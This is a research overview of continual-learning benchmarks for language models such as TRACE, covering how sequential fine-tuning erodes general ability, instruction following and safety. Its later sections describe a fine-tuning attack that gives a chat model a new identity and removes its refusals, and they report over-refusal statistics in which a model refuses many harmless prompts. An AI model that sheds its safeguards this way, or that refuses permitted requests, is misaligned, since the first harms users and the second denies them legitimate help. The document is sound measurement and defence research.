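# Continual-learning benchmarks for language models that track safety and instruction following

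## Training on one task after another, and how forgetting is scored

Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks in turn, with little or no access to data from the earlier ones. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse, sometimes drastically, at what it learned before. Researchers long measured this as lost accuracy on tasks such as sorting images or news articles. But developers also train large language models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before release, and further training may weaken both behaviors, even on material as ordinary as city council minutes. Since 2023, a small group of benchmarks has tracked these losses alongside accuracy on the new tasks. The best known is *TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

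The *starting model* is the instruction-tuned, safety-trained model before further training. *Sequential fine-tuning* means training that model on a series of tasks, one after another. *Alignment decay* is a fall in instruction following or safety, relative to the starting model, after sequential fine-tuning.

### What the starting model has learned

A language model fresh from pretraining predicts the next word of web text, so it may continue a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it to follow instructions instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3. The model first trained on human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked its outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally,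 reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion.

The tuning lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning. So the step that produces an instruction-following model already causes some forgetting, and training on old data helps reduce it.

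The Llama 2 chat models, which serve as starting models in TRACE and several later experiments, learned to refuse unsafe requests through safety training. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) describes the process. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, together with safe replies, and the model was trained on a few thousand of these pairs. Meta then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward model for safety. It also had the model answer risky prompts with a hidden preamble telling it to be safe, then trained it to give the same answers without the preamble. An early version wrote a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars when asked, but the final version declined and explained why.

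More safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests. It still wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but it refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

### Why developers train it again

Training a large model from scratch costs too much to repeat whenever something changes. In *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) list facts, specialist domains, languages, the use of new tools, values and preferences as things developers want to update. Letting the model look up documents can supply new facts, but by their account a new language or skill requires more training. Even within one company, training no longer has a clear end. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the work after pretraining as a long series of updates, each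 of which can weaken what the model learned from earlier ones.

A model forgets old tasks because one set of weights serves every task, and training adjusts those weights to reduce error on the current data. If that data leaves out the old tasks, nothing in the training objective preserves performance on them. *Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) collects figures for BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on five text-classification datasets. Separate copies of the model, each trained on one dataset, averaged 73.9% accuracy. A single copy trained on the five in turn averaged 18.4% at the end, with results ranging from 4.5% to 27.8% depending only on the order of the tasks.

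What a model forgets depends on the kind of training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) distinguishes facts and language, which are fairly easy to test for, from the behaviour that instruction tuning teaches. That behaviour is brittle but returns readily when the model sees old examples again. The loss of values is harder to detect because there is no fixed answer key to check against.

### The score matrix

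Almost every measure in this field is computed from one table of scores. After each round of training, the researcher tests the model on all the tasks and records the scores. R(t,i) is the score on task i after training on task t. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) sets out this table and the averages that researchers still compute from it.

Here is a made-up case with three tasks, scored out of 100:

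| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 71 | 70 | – |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

Overall performance is the average of the bottom row. With T tasks in all:

$$OP_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R(T,i)$$

In the example that is (60 + 65 + 60) / 3, or 61.7.

Backward transfer compares the bottom row with the diagonal, where each task's score stands as it was just after the model learned it:

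$$BWT_T = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,i)-R(i,i)\big)$$

Task 1 fell from 80 to 60 and task 2 from 70 to 65, changes of −20 and −5 that average −12.5. The average covers only these two tasks because task 3 has had no time to be forgotten. Neither formula uses the 71 in the middle row, or any other score recorded between learning a task and the end of the sequence.

Wang and colleagues print the backward transfer formula with division by T, the number of tasks so far, while Wu and colleagues keep the original T − 1. With three tasks, dividing by T would turn a score of −12.5 into −8.3. With eight tasks, as in TRACE, it makes the score one eighth smaller in magnitude, which is enough to mislead anyone comparing backward transfer across papers.

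Neither average means much alone. A model that scored 60, 65 and 60 when it learned the tasks, and the same at the end, would also have an overall performance of 61.7, but its backward transfer would be zero because it had learned less and forgotten nothing. The amount of training on each task also affects forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network to read handwritten digits at 20 different rotations, one rotation after another. With one pass over each task's data, backward transfer was −0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. With five passes, it was −0.40, and average accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.43.

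A larger gap for anyone interested in safety is that every column of the matrix belongs to a task in the training sequence, so the matrix doesn't cover behavior such as refusing to write scam emails. Measuring how alignment decays requires extra columns for test sets that the sequence never trains on, and a row zero for the starting model. TRACE's three "delta" measures, for general ability, instruction following and safety, average the change from row zero across such columns.

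### Ways of training, and of limiting the damage

*Full fine-tuning* updates every weight in the model. It needs the most memory, and it is the usual baseline.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then runs on W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together hold about 65,500. According to *LoRA* (2021), the method can cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. The model can still forget even though its original weights stay fixed, because its answers depend on W + BA, and a small BA can change them a great deal.

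*Replay* mixes stored examples of earlier tasks or behaviour into the training on a new task. It is simple and often effective. But someone who downloads a finished chat model rarely has the data used to train it to refuse, and has to find substitutes to preserve its safety training.

*Regularization* adds a penalty to the training objective that discourages changes to weights the earlier tasks relied on. It stores no old examples. Elastic weight consolidation, the standard example, estimates how important each weight is and penalizes changes to the more important ones more heavily. Wang and colleagues point out that many regularization methods have to store gradients from past tasks, which takes a lot of memory when a model has billions of weights. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method borrows from both approaches. It keeps old examples and uses them to correct any weight update that would raise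 the error on them.

### Scoring refusals

Replies to harmful requests can't be checked against an answer key the way classification answers can, so researchers usually score them with a *judge model*, a language model or classifier that reads both the request and the reply.

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully; lower is safer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

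$$ASR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where f(x_i) is the model's reply to the i-th of N prompts, y is the harmful behaviour that the prompts try to bring out, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Attack" comes from red teaming, where people or programs craft prompts to get past a model's defences, but the same fraction works for harmful requests put plainly. Details that look minor can move it. With the cruder judges of earlier work, which searched replies for set phrases, changing the permitted length of the reply shifted the rate by up to 30%.

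The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It should be reported with the attack success rate, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. In continual learning, a model can score well on both measures and still be useless. For example, a long run of multiple-choice training could leave a model replying "B" to everything. Its attack success rate would be zero because it never answers harmfully, and its over-refusal rate may also be zero because it never refuses. Only a test of whether the replies are useful would detect this failure.

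Three prompt collections come up repeatedly:

- HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving an image, in seven categories that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and copyright violation.
- XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, pairs 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") with 200 prompts that a model should refuse.
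- OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, contains 80,000 machine-written safe prompts that models are prone to refuse, a subset of about 1,000 hard ones, and 600 toxic prompts as a check.

On XSTest, the largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Its over-refusal rate is 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Cui and colleagues observe that by 2024 XSTest had become too easy for the newest models. Across the 32 models they tested on their own prompts, the rank correlation between refusing toxic requests and refusing safe ones was 0.89. Because the two are so closely linked, a drop in refusals after fine-tuning could mean that the model has become less safe, less overcautious, or both.

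### Benchmarks that tracked accuracy alone

Earlier continual-learning benchmarks for language include none of this. The standard one consisted of the five text-classification sets on which BERT did badly: AG News, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, DBpedia and Yahoo Answers. Razdaibiedina and colleagues extended it to 15 tasks by adding IMDB film reviews and nine tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of English language-understanding tests. They ran it on BERT and T5, another model from before the chatbot era, and reported average test scores after training on the last task.

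Leaving safety out made sense at the time. These models had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so they had no refusal behavior to lose, and every task came with labels that allowed automatic scoring. The design worked poorly once chat models arrived. Wang and colleagues complain that the tasks are too simple for large models, and that many of the datasets had since been added to the instruction-tuning collections used to train such models. Tasks a model has already seen are a poor test of how it learns new ones.

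Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) published *CITB* in the same month as TRACE. They first taught a small T5 model to follow instructions on 100 tasks, then trained it on a stream of 19 dialogue tasks or a longer stream of 38 tasks. They re-tested it on the original instruction tasks and on 119 tasks outside its training, because they reasoned that keeping existing abilities matters more for such a model than gaining new ones. Plain sequential fine-tuning did about as well as the specialized methods. They scored all the tests with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer. ROUGE-L is poorly suited to scoring refusals, which a model can phrase in many ways, and CITB has no safety test.

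### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Also in October 2023, research outside continual learning provided evidence that safety needed its own test. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then gave them 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and the main measure was the share of replies rated 5.

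Deliberate attacks worked very well, but training on harmless data also made the models less safe, which is the result that matters here. One pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, raised the share of replies rated most harmful from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. More passes did not always do so. The paper's tentative explanation is that an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers.

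Qi and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. The model may forget its safety training, as it would any earlier task, or training it to be helpful may make it less willing to refuse even if it forgets nothing. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%, and nothing they tried on this dataset brought the rate back near the original 5.5%. Neither these results nor any other single round of training on general instructions can show which explanation is right. The distinction matters for continual learning because a series of narrow tasks with short factual answers pushes the model towards helpfulness much less than Alpaca does. Such tasks should still weaken refusals if forgetting is the cause, but they might do little harm if the cause is training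 for helpfulness.

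## TRACE and the loss of general ability

TRACE trains a chat model on eight tasks in a fixed order. Wang and colleagues chose tasks that they expected to be hard for chat models and absent from the models' earlier training. After training, they test the model on those tasks, and also on safety, instruction following, and general abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, none of which the tasks teach directly.

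### The eight tasks

| Order | Task | What the model reads | What it should write | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-STANCE | A Chinese social media post and a topic | A letter: support, oppose or neutral | Accuracy |
| 2 | FOMC | A passage from the US central bank's minutes, press conferences or speeches | A letter: dovish, hawkish or neutral | Accuracy |
| 3 | MeetingBank | A city council transcript, about 2,850 words on average | A summary | ROUGE-L |
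| 4 | Py150 | The first part of a Python program | The next line | Edit similarity |
| 5 | ScienceQA | A school science question with options | A letter, then the reasons | Accuracy |
| 6 | NumGLUE-cm | A short arithmetic problem | A number | Accuracy |
| 7 | NumGLUE-ds | A short arithmetic problem | A number | Accuracy |
| 8 | 20Minuten | A Swiss news article in German | A simplified version | SARI |

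Each task has 5,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples. Edit similarity compares two strings character by character, and SARI is a metric for text simplification. Overall performance is the plain average of all eight scores, although *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't share a common scale. The German task hardly affects comparisons. Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 39.5 on it with no training, given six solved examples in the prompt, and 40.8 after training on the whole sequence.

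### Models, methods and results

The five starting models are the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), two Vicuna chat models of the same sizes, and a 7B chat model from the Chinese company Baichuan. Wang and colleagues tried four approaches on each:

- Full fine-tuning on one task after another, at a learning rate of 0.00001. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.
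- LoRA on one task after another, at a learning rate of 0.0001.
- Replay, which mixes in 10% of the data from earlier tasks and adds examples from LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen instructions and answers.
- In-context learning, which involves no training. The prompt simply includes six solved examples of the task.

The table gives overall performance, with backward transfer in brackets.

| Approach | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Baichuan 7B |
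|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 55.5 (+2.6%) | 56.6 (+0.4%) | 55.3 (+0.2%) | 56.9 (+0.6%) | 51.7 (+1.1%) |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.7 (−8.3%) | 49.9 (−7.0%) | 49.2 (−8.4%) | 51.7 (−5.9%) | 43.4 (−15.4%) |
| LoRA | 12.7 (−45.7%) | 28.0 (−36.5%) | 33.4 (−23.7%) | 31.6 (−28.4%) | 43.8 (−9.0%) |
| In-context learning | 38.9 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 44.6 |

Replay did best for every model. Its backward transfer was slightly positive, meaning that scores on earlier tasks rose a little, on average, after the model trained on later ones. LoRA did worst for four of the five models. At the end of its LoRA run, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored about a third of what it scores with six examples in the prompt.

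The paper's formula for backward transfer divides by t, but the values in its table match the original formula, which divides by t − 1. For Llama-2-7B-Chat under full training, the changes on the seven earlier tasks add up to −57.8 points, and dividing by seven gives the reported −8.3. Readers can therefore compare these values directly with those in papers that use the original formula.

Wang and colleagues conclude that full training beats LoRA when the new tasks are the priority, but the two methods were trained differently. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, but these LoRA runs also made more passes over the data, three to seven per task against one to five. The schedule for full training is itself uncertain, because an appendix lists the same eight final scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat under five passes over every task. And Baichuan's model forgot less with LoRA than with full training.

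### Scores that fall to zero and come back

The score matrices in the appendix show a temporary drop in scores on FOMC, the central bank task, that isn't visible in the averages. Under full training, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 73.5 on FOMC right after learning it and 65.8 two tasks later. Its score fell to 0 after it trained on ScienceQA, then rose to 59.5 after the next task, with no further training on FOMC. All five models followed this pattern, scoring between 0 and 3 on FOMC after ScienceQA and between 36 and 75 one task later.

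Guessing among FOMC's three options would score about 33, so forgetting what "hawkish" means can't by itself explain a score of zero. The answer format is a more likely cause. FOMC's answers are single letters, and *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official scoring requires the reply to match the reference exactly. ScienceQA's answers continue with an explanation. A model that learns this format and replies "B" followed by its reasons gets no credit on FOMC, even when B is right.

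Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on TRACE in a second task order, which starts with the two arithmetic tasks and ends with ScienceQA. Under full training, overall performance was 32.9, compared with 48.7 in the standard order, and backward transfer was −22.1%. Most of the gap in overall performance comes from FOMC and C-STANCE, which both expect a single letter as the answer. Their scores were 58.7 and 47.0 before ScienceQA, and both were 0 afterwards. If they had kept their earlier scores, overall performance would have been 46.0. In the standard order, three more tasks follow ScienceQA, which gives the model a chance to return to letter-only answers.

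The LoRA figure of 12.7 has the same weakness. After seven tasks, that model averaged 34.0 on the tasks it had trained on. After the eighth, German news, it scored 0 on ScienceQA and on both arithmetic tasks, and its Python score fell from 45.2 to 0.4. The Python score had also dropped to 0.4 after training on ScienceQA, then recovered to 49.5 one task later. So the final figure may reflect the last task more than any permanent loss of ability.

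Other researchers get quite different numbers from nominally the same experiment. For sequential LoRA training of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhang and colleagues report an overall performance of 34.3 and a backward transfer of −18.5% in their main comparison, but an overall performance of 38.2 elsewhere in the same paper. They warn that published TRACE results come from different training schedules, some with a single pass per task. With their own method, which stores a few examples from each task and penalizes changes in the model's internal activations on them, a LoRA run on the same starting model reached an overall performance of 52.7 and a backward transfer of only −0.5%, so LoRA training does not inevitably make a model forget TRACE's tasks.

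### An average that hides a collapse

TRACE's three deltas share one formula:

$$\Delta R_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(R(t,i)-R(0,i)\big)$$

Here R(0,i) is the starting model's score on test set i, and M is the number of test sets. The General Ability Delta, the Instruction Following Delta and the Safety Delta differ only in which test sets they average. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge instruction following and safety, and found that instruction following fell markedly and safety changed little.

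For general ability they used six tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school-level math word problems, and BBH collects 23 hard reasoning tasks. TyDiQA asks questions about passages in 11 languages, BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a text, and PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. Here are the two Llama 2 models before and after full training on all eight tasks:

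| Test | 7B before | 7B after | Change | 13B before | 13B after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.56 | 46.43 | −0.13 | 54.61 | 41.88 | −12.73 |
| GSM8K | 26.08 | 3.49 | −22.59 | 43.14 | 2.12 | −41.02 |
| BBH | 40.23 | 30.11 | −10.12 | 49.70 | 19.47 | −30.23 |
| TyDiQA | 23.47 | 33.23 | +9.76 | 27.65 | 32.27 | +4.62 |
| BoolQ | 70.55 | 77.89 | +7.34 | 81.50 | 82.08 | +0.58 |
| PIQA | 76.22 | 76.50 | +0.28 | 78.24 | 77.15 | −1.09 |
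| **General Ability Delta** | | | **−2.58** | | | **−13.32** |

For the 7B model, the six changes add up to −15.46, so the delta, which is their average, is −2.58. A model that dropped 2.58 points on every test would have the same delta. This model went from solving about a quarter of the GSM8K problems to about one in thirty, and gains on TyDiQA and BoolQ made up for most of the loss in the average. Vicuna-7B and the Baichuan model follow the same pattern, with deltas of −2.77 and −2.89. Their GSM8K scores fell from 23.65 to 3.87 and from 33.21 to 4.25, respectively.

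The average also hides differences between methods. LoRA gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a General Ability Delta of −7.03, a much larger drop than full training caused. But the model scored 14.71 on GSM8K after LoRA, over four times its score after full training. Its largest loss with LoRA was on BoolQ, where it fell by 17 points. Replay was clearly the best method on the trained tasks, but it left the GSM8K score at 3.03. On BBH, the 13B model scored 17 points higher with replay than without.

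The 13B model lost much more than the 7B model, partly because it started higher and both ended near the bottom on GSM8K. Its higher starting scores can't fully explain the difference, because it also finished below the 7B model on MMLU and BBH, where it had started well ahead.

These results are best quoted from the table. The paper's abstract gives the 13B model's starting GSM8K score as 28.8%, but the table and a detailed listing in the appendix both give 43.14%. The fall is about 27 points from the first figure and 41 from the second. The discussion of results also gives 41.88 and 46.43 as the General Ability Deltas of the two Llama models, but these are their MMLU scores after training.

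The rise on TyDiQA also needs careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese and German tasks may have helped with the other languages in TyDiQA, which includes neither. Shorter answers could also raise the score, because the test measures word overlap with a short reference and a wordy reply therefore loses points even when it is correct. The LoRA run of the 13B model somewhat supports the second explanation. Its average TyDiQA score barely moved, yet exact matches rose from 2.4% to 16.4% in Arabic and from 0.5% to 10.1% in Thai.

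### Training on worked reasoning

Wang and colleagues tracked BBH scores through the sequence and found that they rose after ScienceQA and fell after the other tasks. ScienceQA's answers include reasons, while the answers in the two NumGLUE tasks are bare numbers. The NumGLUE tasks ought to exercise a model's arithmetic, but they may instead teach it to skip the working. GSM8K problems take several steps, and a model that gives a number without working through them will usually get them wrong.

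This led to the paper's proposed remedy, *reasoning-augmented continual learning*. People wrote out the reasoning for three examples per task, and GPT-4 used these as a guide to write reasoning for the rest. The researchers checked the results against the known answers and approved 94% of the 100 samples they reviewed by hand. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 500 such examples per task, a tenth of the usual amount.

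Overall performance was 46.6, close to the 48.7 from 5,000 ordinary examples per task and about double the 23.0 from 500 ordinary ones. Backward transfer was −13.5%, worse than the −8.3% of the full-sized run. On GSM8K, the model scored 12.7 points higher than after ordinary sequential training, which puts it at about 16 and recovers a little over half of the loss.

The method's benefit is hard to estimate for two reasons. The GSM8K comparison appears to be with the run on 5,000 examples per task, so some of the difference may come from doing a tenth as much training. TRACE lists lighter training among the method's advantages. The doubled score on the trained tasks also depends on a weak baseline. According to an appendix, ordinary training on 500 examples per task reaches 39.1 with five passes over every task, which would cut the advantage from about 24 points to 7.5. It is plausible that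 worked answers protect reasoning, but testing this requires a comparison with equal amounts of training.

### How much is the training recipe?

Gentler training might have taught the same tasks with less loss of old abilities. TRACE can't settle this, because Wang and colleagues varied the number of examples and passes but report only the effect on the trained tasks.

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach showed in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* how much learning rate and batch size can affect the loss of general ability. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-style questions with two passes over the data, and measured its average score on five other tests covering instruction following, math and safety. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 128 examples, the MMLU score rose by 9.3 points and the average on the other tests fell by 33.0. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches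 of 16, the MMLU score rose by 12.1 points and the average on the other tests rose by 0.55.

Training a model on a new task often lowers its general ability slightly, but the size of the loss depends on the training recipe. Two recipes for teaching Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools scored 67.4 and 66.3 on the new task, but the average on six older abilities fell from 65.0 to 54.3 with the first and to 63.5 with the second. A model trained on chemistry questions and then on tool use forgot much of its chemistry when the learning rate and batch size were higher. Lowering both for the tool-use training alone was enough to prevent this.

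Someone who tunes only for the new task can't tell which runs harm the model's old abilities. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training itself, such as how far the weights had moved, but found none that separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. The old abilities therefore have to be tested. A few tests can be enough, since they chose the same settings using three (MMLU, a math test and a test of refusing harmful prompts) as they did using their full set of nine.

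Tuning doesn't always remove the trade-off. On questions from the US bar exam, the recipe with the best combined result gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points of older ability. Recipes that lost less than 2 points gained only 7.3. Here, a method that trains the model partly on its own answers did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Their results also show, like the General Ability Delta, that an average can hide losses in individual abilities. For chemistry, the selected recipe lowered the average over nine older abilities by 1.4 points. Within that average, instruction following fell from 73.3 to 64.2, while code generation rose from 60.1 to 65.9. On the two safety tests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) fell from 21.5 to 18.0, and the score for handling harmful prompts fell from 77.2 to 75.1.

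At the harshest settings, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on average on tests where the model writes a free-form answer, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. TRACE's results look similar. The two tests whose scores collapsed, GSM8K and BBH, require written answers. For MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA, Wang and colleagues checked which of the given answers the model rated most probable. A model that no longer writes out its steps may retain more knowledge than its score suggests.

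The training recipe probably accounts for a good deal of TRACE's damage with LoRA, since other groups get scores about three times as high with the same method and starting model. For full training, it is harder to say how much the recipe matters. TRACE used a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as in the gentle Llama-3.1-8B recipe, but with larger batches and up to five passes per task. A lower rate might help, but the training answers that consist only of a number seem at least as likely to have caused the loss of arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues did not run TRACE, so their results can't be used to decide between these two explanations.

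### Newer models on the same tasks

Newer models learn TRACE's tasks better than Llama 2, but they still forget. The table shows results for full training in the standard order, with backward transfer in brackets. The first three rows come from Chen and colleagues, and the last comes from *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

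| Starting model | No replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8 (−17.1%) | 58.3 (−5.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 (−13.9%) | 62.6 (−4.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.3 (−10.9%) | 65.9 (−3.4%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.7 (−7.2%) | 62.6 (−4.1%) |

These are small open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Very little replay was enough to help them. Chen and colleagues replayed 1% of the earlier data, and Li and colleagues kept 50 old examples in total.

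The forgetting figures don't show that newer models are more fragile than Llama 2, because Chen and colleagues made three to seven passes over each task, a schedule that TRACE used only for LoRA. Some of their numbers are also questionable. The eight task scores printed for Qwen2.5-7B without replay average 57.7, not the reported 55.0. On six of the eight tasks, those scores differ from Qwen3-8B's by almost exactly 0.4 points, which is odd for two separately trained models. On FOMC, Qwen3-8B ends at 28.8, while the smaller Qwen3-4B ends at 68.0 in Li and colleagues' experiment. FOMC scores have collapsed and recovered before, so differences in answer format could easily account for that gap.

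Chen and colleagues propose replaying the model's own answers in place of the original ones. After each task, the model answers old prompts again, and the best-scoring answers go into the next round of training. They reason that a model forgets when its behavior on old prompts drifts, and that training on its own answers pulls it back towards what it already does. With 1% replay, this improved Qwen3-8B's overall performance from 65.9 to 68.1 and its backward transfer from −3.4% to −2.0%. With 10% replay on Qwen2.5-7B, the model still forgot less than with the original answers, but its overall performance was no better (65.9 against 66.1).

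Joshi and colleagues dispute the broader theory behind such methods, which is that models forget because they are trained on answers they didn't write. In their experiments, well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning roughly matched a method based on the model's own answers on two of three tasks. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, so their comparison doesn't show how much better ordinary fine-tuning could do on TRACE with settings chosen to limit forgetting.

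None of this newer work on TRACE reports the three deltas. Zhang, Chen, Li and their colleagues all use the eight tasks to measure overall performance and backward transfer, a return to the accuracy-only design that TRACE was meant to replace. Chen and colleagues describe preserving instruction following as the goal that matters in practice, but their two measures cover only the trained tasks.

The closest thing to a test of general ability is a separate experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, then on summarization and creative writing, with no replay. Its GSM8K score fell from 75.8 to 8.4, and it stopped using the marker meant to precede the final answer. When they had the model match its earlier predictions on 64 stored prompts per old task, it kept using the marker and scored 74.3.

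That looks like a clear case of lost format, but the results for the smaller models in the same study are harder to explain that way. Qwen3-1.7B also dropped the marker almost entirely after ordinary training, yet still got 30.4% of the problems right, down from 46.2%. With the stored prompts, it used the marker in 89% of its answers but got only 24.0% right, so keeping the format did not preserve its arithmetic.

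## How well models still follow instructions

TRACE tests instruction following with 475 open-ended prompts. Of these, 175 come from Self-Instruct, a collection of everyday requests such as drafting an email or a social media post, and 300 come from LIMA, which draws mainly on questions from community forums. The starting model and the trained model both answer every prompt. GPT-4 then compares the two answers and picks the more helpful one or declares a tie. It judges each pair in both orders, because a judge model may favor an answer for its position alone.

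Wang and colleagues report how often the trained model won, tied and lost against the starting model:

| Training method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12% | 30% | 58% |
| Replay | 15% | 31% | 55% |
| Reasoning-augmented training | 20% | 30% | 50% |

After full training, the model answered well over half of the prompts worse than before and about one in eight better. The paper doesn't name the model, but it is probably Llama-2-7B-Chat, the only one given reasoning-augmented training. LoRA damaged instruction following more than full training or replay did, so Wang and colleagues advise caution with it.

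With 475 prompts, the three-point gap in losses between full training and replay could easily be due to chance. The eight-point gap between full and reasoning-augmented training is less likely to be due to chance, but the reasoning-augmented runs used a tenth of the usual data, which may explain part of the gap.

### What a preference leaves out

Wang and colleagues use the win rate as a stand-in for the Instruction Following Delta as TRACE defines it, which can't be calculated directly from a pairwise comparison because neither model gets a score of its own. If a tie counted as half a win, the three methods would score about 27, 30 and 35. Two equally good models would each score 50, so the deltas would be roughly −23, −20 and −15. These would still be hard to compare across models, because each model is compared with its own earlier version, and a strong starting model is harder to beat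 than a weak one.

The judging prompt also covers helpfulness, which isn't quite the same as following instructions. Five of TRACE's eight tasks train the model to answer with a letter, a number or a single line of code. A model that still answers this briefly when asked for an email will probably lose the comparison, even if its one-line email does everything the user asked. GPT-4 is instructed to disregard length, but a very short email is often less helpful. GPT-4 had to explain each verdict, but the paper doesn't include a tally of these explanations, which might have shown what failures were common.

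Wang and colleagues put LIMA examples into the replay data and LIMA prompts into the test, and they don't say whether they kept the two apart. Any overlap would have helped the replay model. Even without overlap, it had been trained on the kind of prompt that makes up 63% of the test. It still lost to the starting model on 55% of prompts, so the small amount of general instruction data they used did little to preserve instruction following.

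### Losing the format but keeping the skill

TRACE's task scores also show a more specific failure to follow instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on FOMC, the central bank task, fell from 0.658 to 0 after training on ScienceQA, then returned to 0.595 after the next task. The drop probably occurred because the model added reasons after the answer letter, and exact-match scoring gives such answers no credit even when the letter is correct.

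Two other runs in the paper's appendix make this explanation much more likely. With replay, which keeps a few letter-only answers in the training data, FOMC accuracy rose slightly after training on ScienceQA, from 0.785 to 0.807.

In the reasoning-augmented run, prompts ask for the reasoning before the answer on every task except Python completion, where the order is reversed. FOMC accuracy fell to 0.002 after training on the Python task, then recovered to 0.563 after training on ScienceQA, the task that lowers it in the ordinary run. The change in the order of answer and reasoning explains both the drop and the recovery, whereas it is hard to see why Python would erase a model's knowledge of monetary policy and school science would restore it.

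One way to check for this is to score the same questions by several methods. In *Thomson*, a report on the further training of a 397-billion-parameter model, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) object that exact-match scores depend on both what a model can do and whether it follows a format. In preliminary experiments on smaller models, they also tried checking which option the model rated most probable, and extracting its answer after letting it reason freely. Comparing option probabilities gave the least noisy results, particularly for models whose instruction following had weakened. A model that scores zero by exact match but still rates the right letter most probable can still do the task but no longer answers in the required format.

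In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the term *spurious forgetting* for cases where a model's score falls sharply but the underlying ability remains. The size of the drops prompted their work, because they found it implausible that a new task could erase the effect of training on 5,000 ScienceQA examples or 100,000 safety examples.

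One study tried to restore a model's safety training after an attack devised by Qi and colleagues. The attack trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples that give it a new identity, which lowered its safety score on a set of harmful requests from 100% to 0%. To repair the model, the researchers collected ten harmful instructions and had the original model write refusals to them. Chen and colleagues summarize the study as finding that ten examples are enough to recover the lost format.

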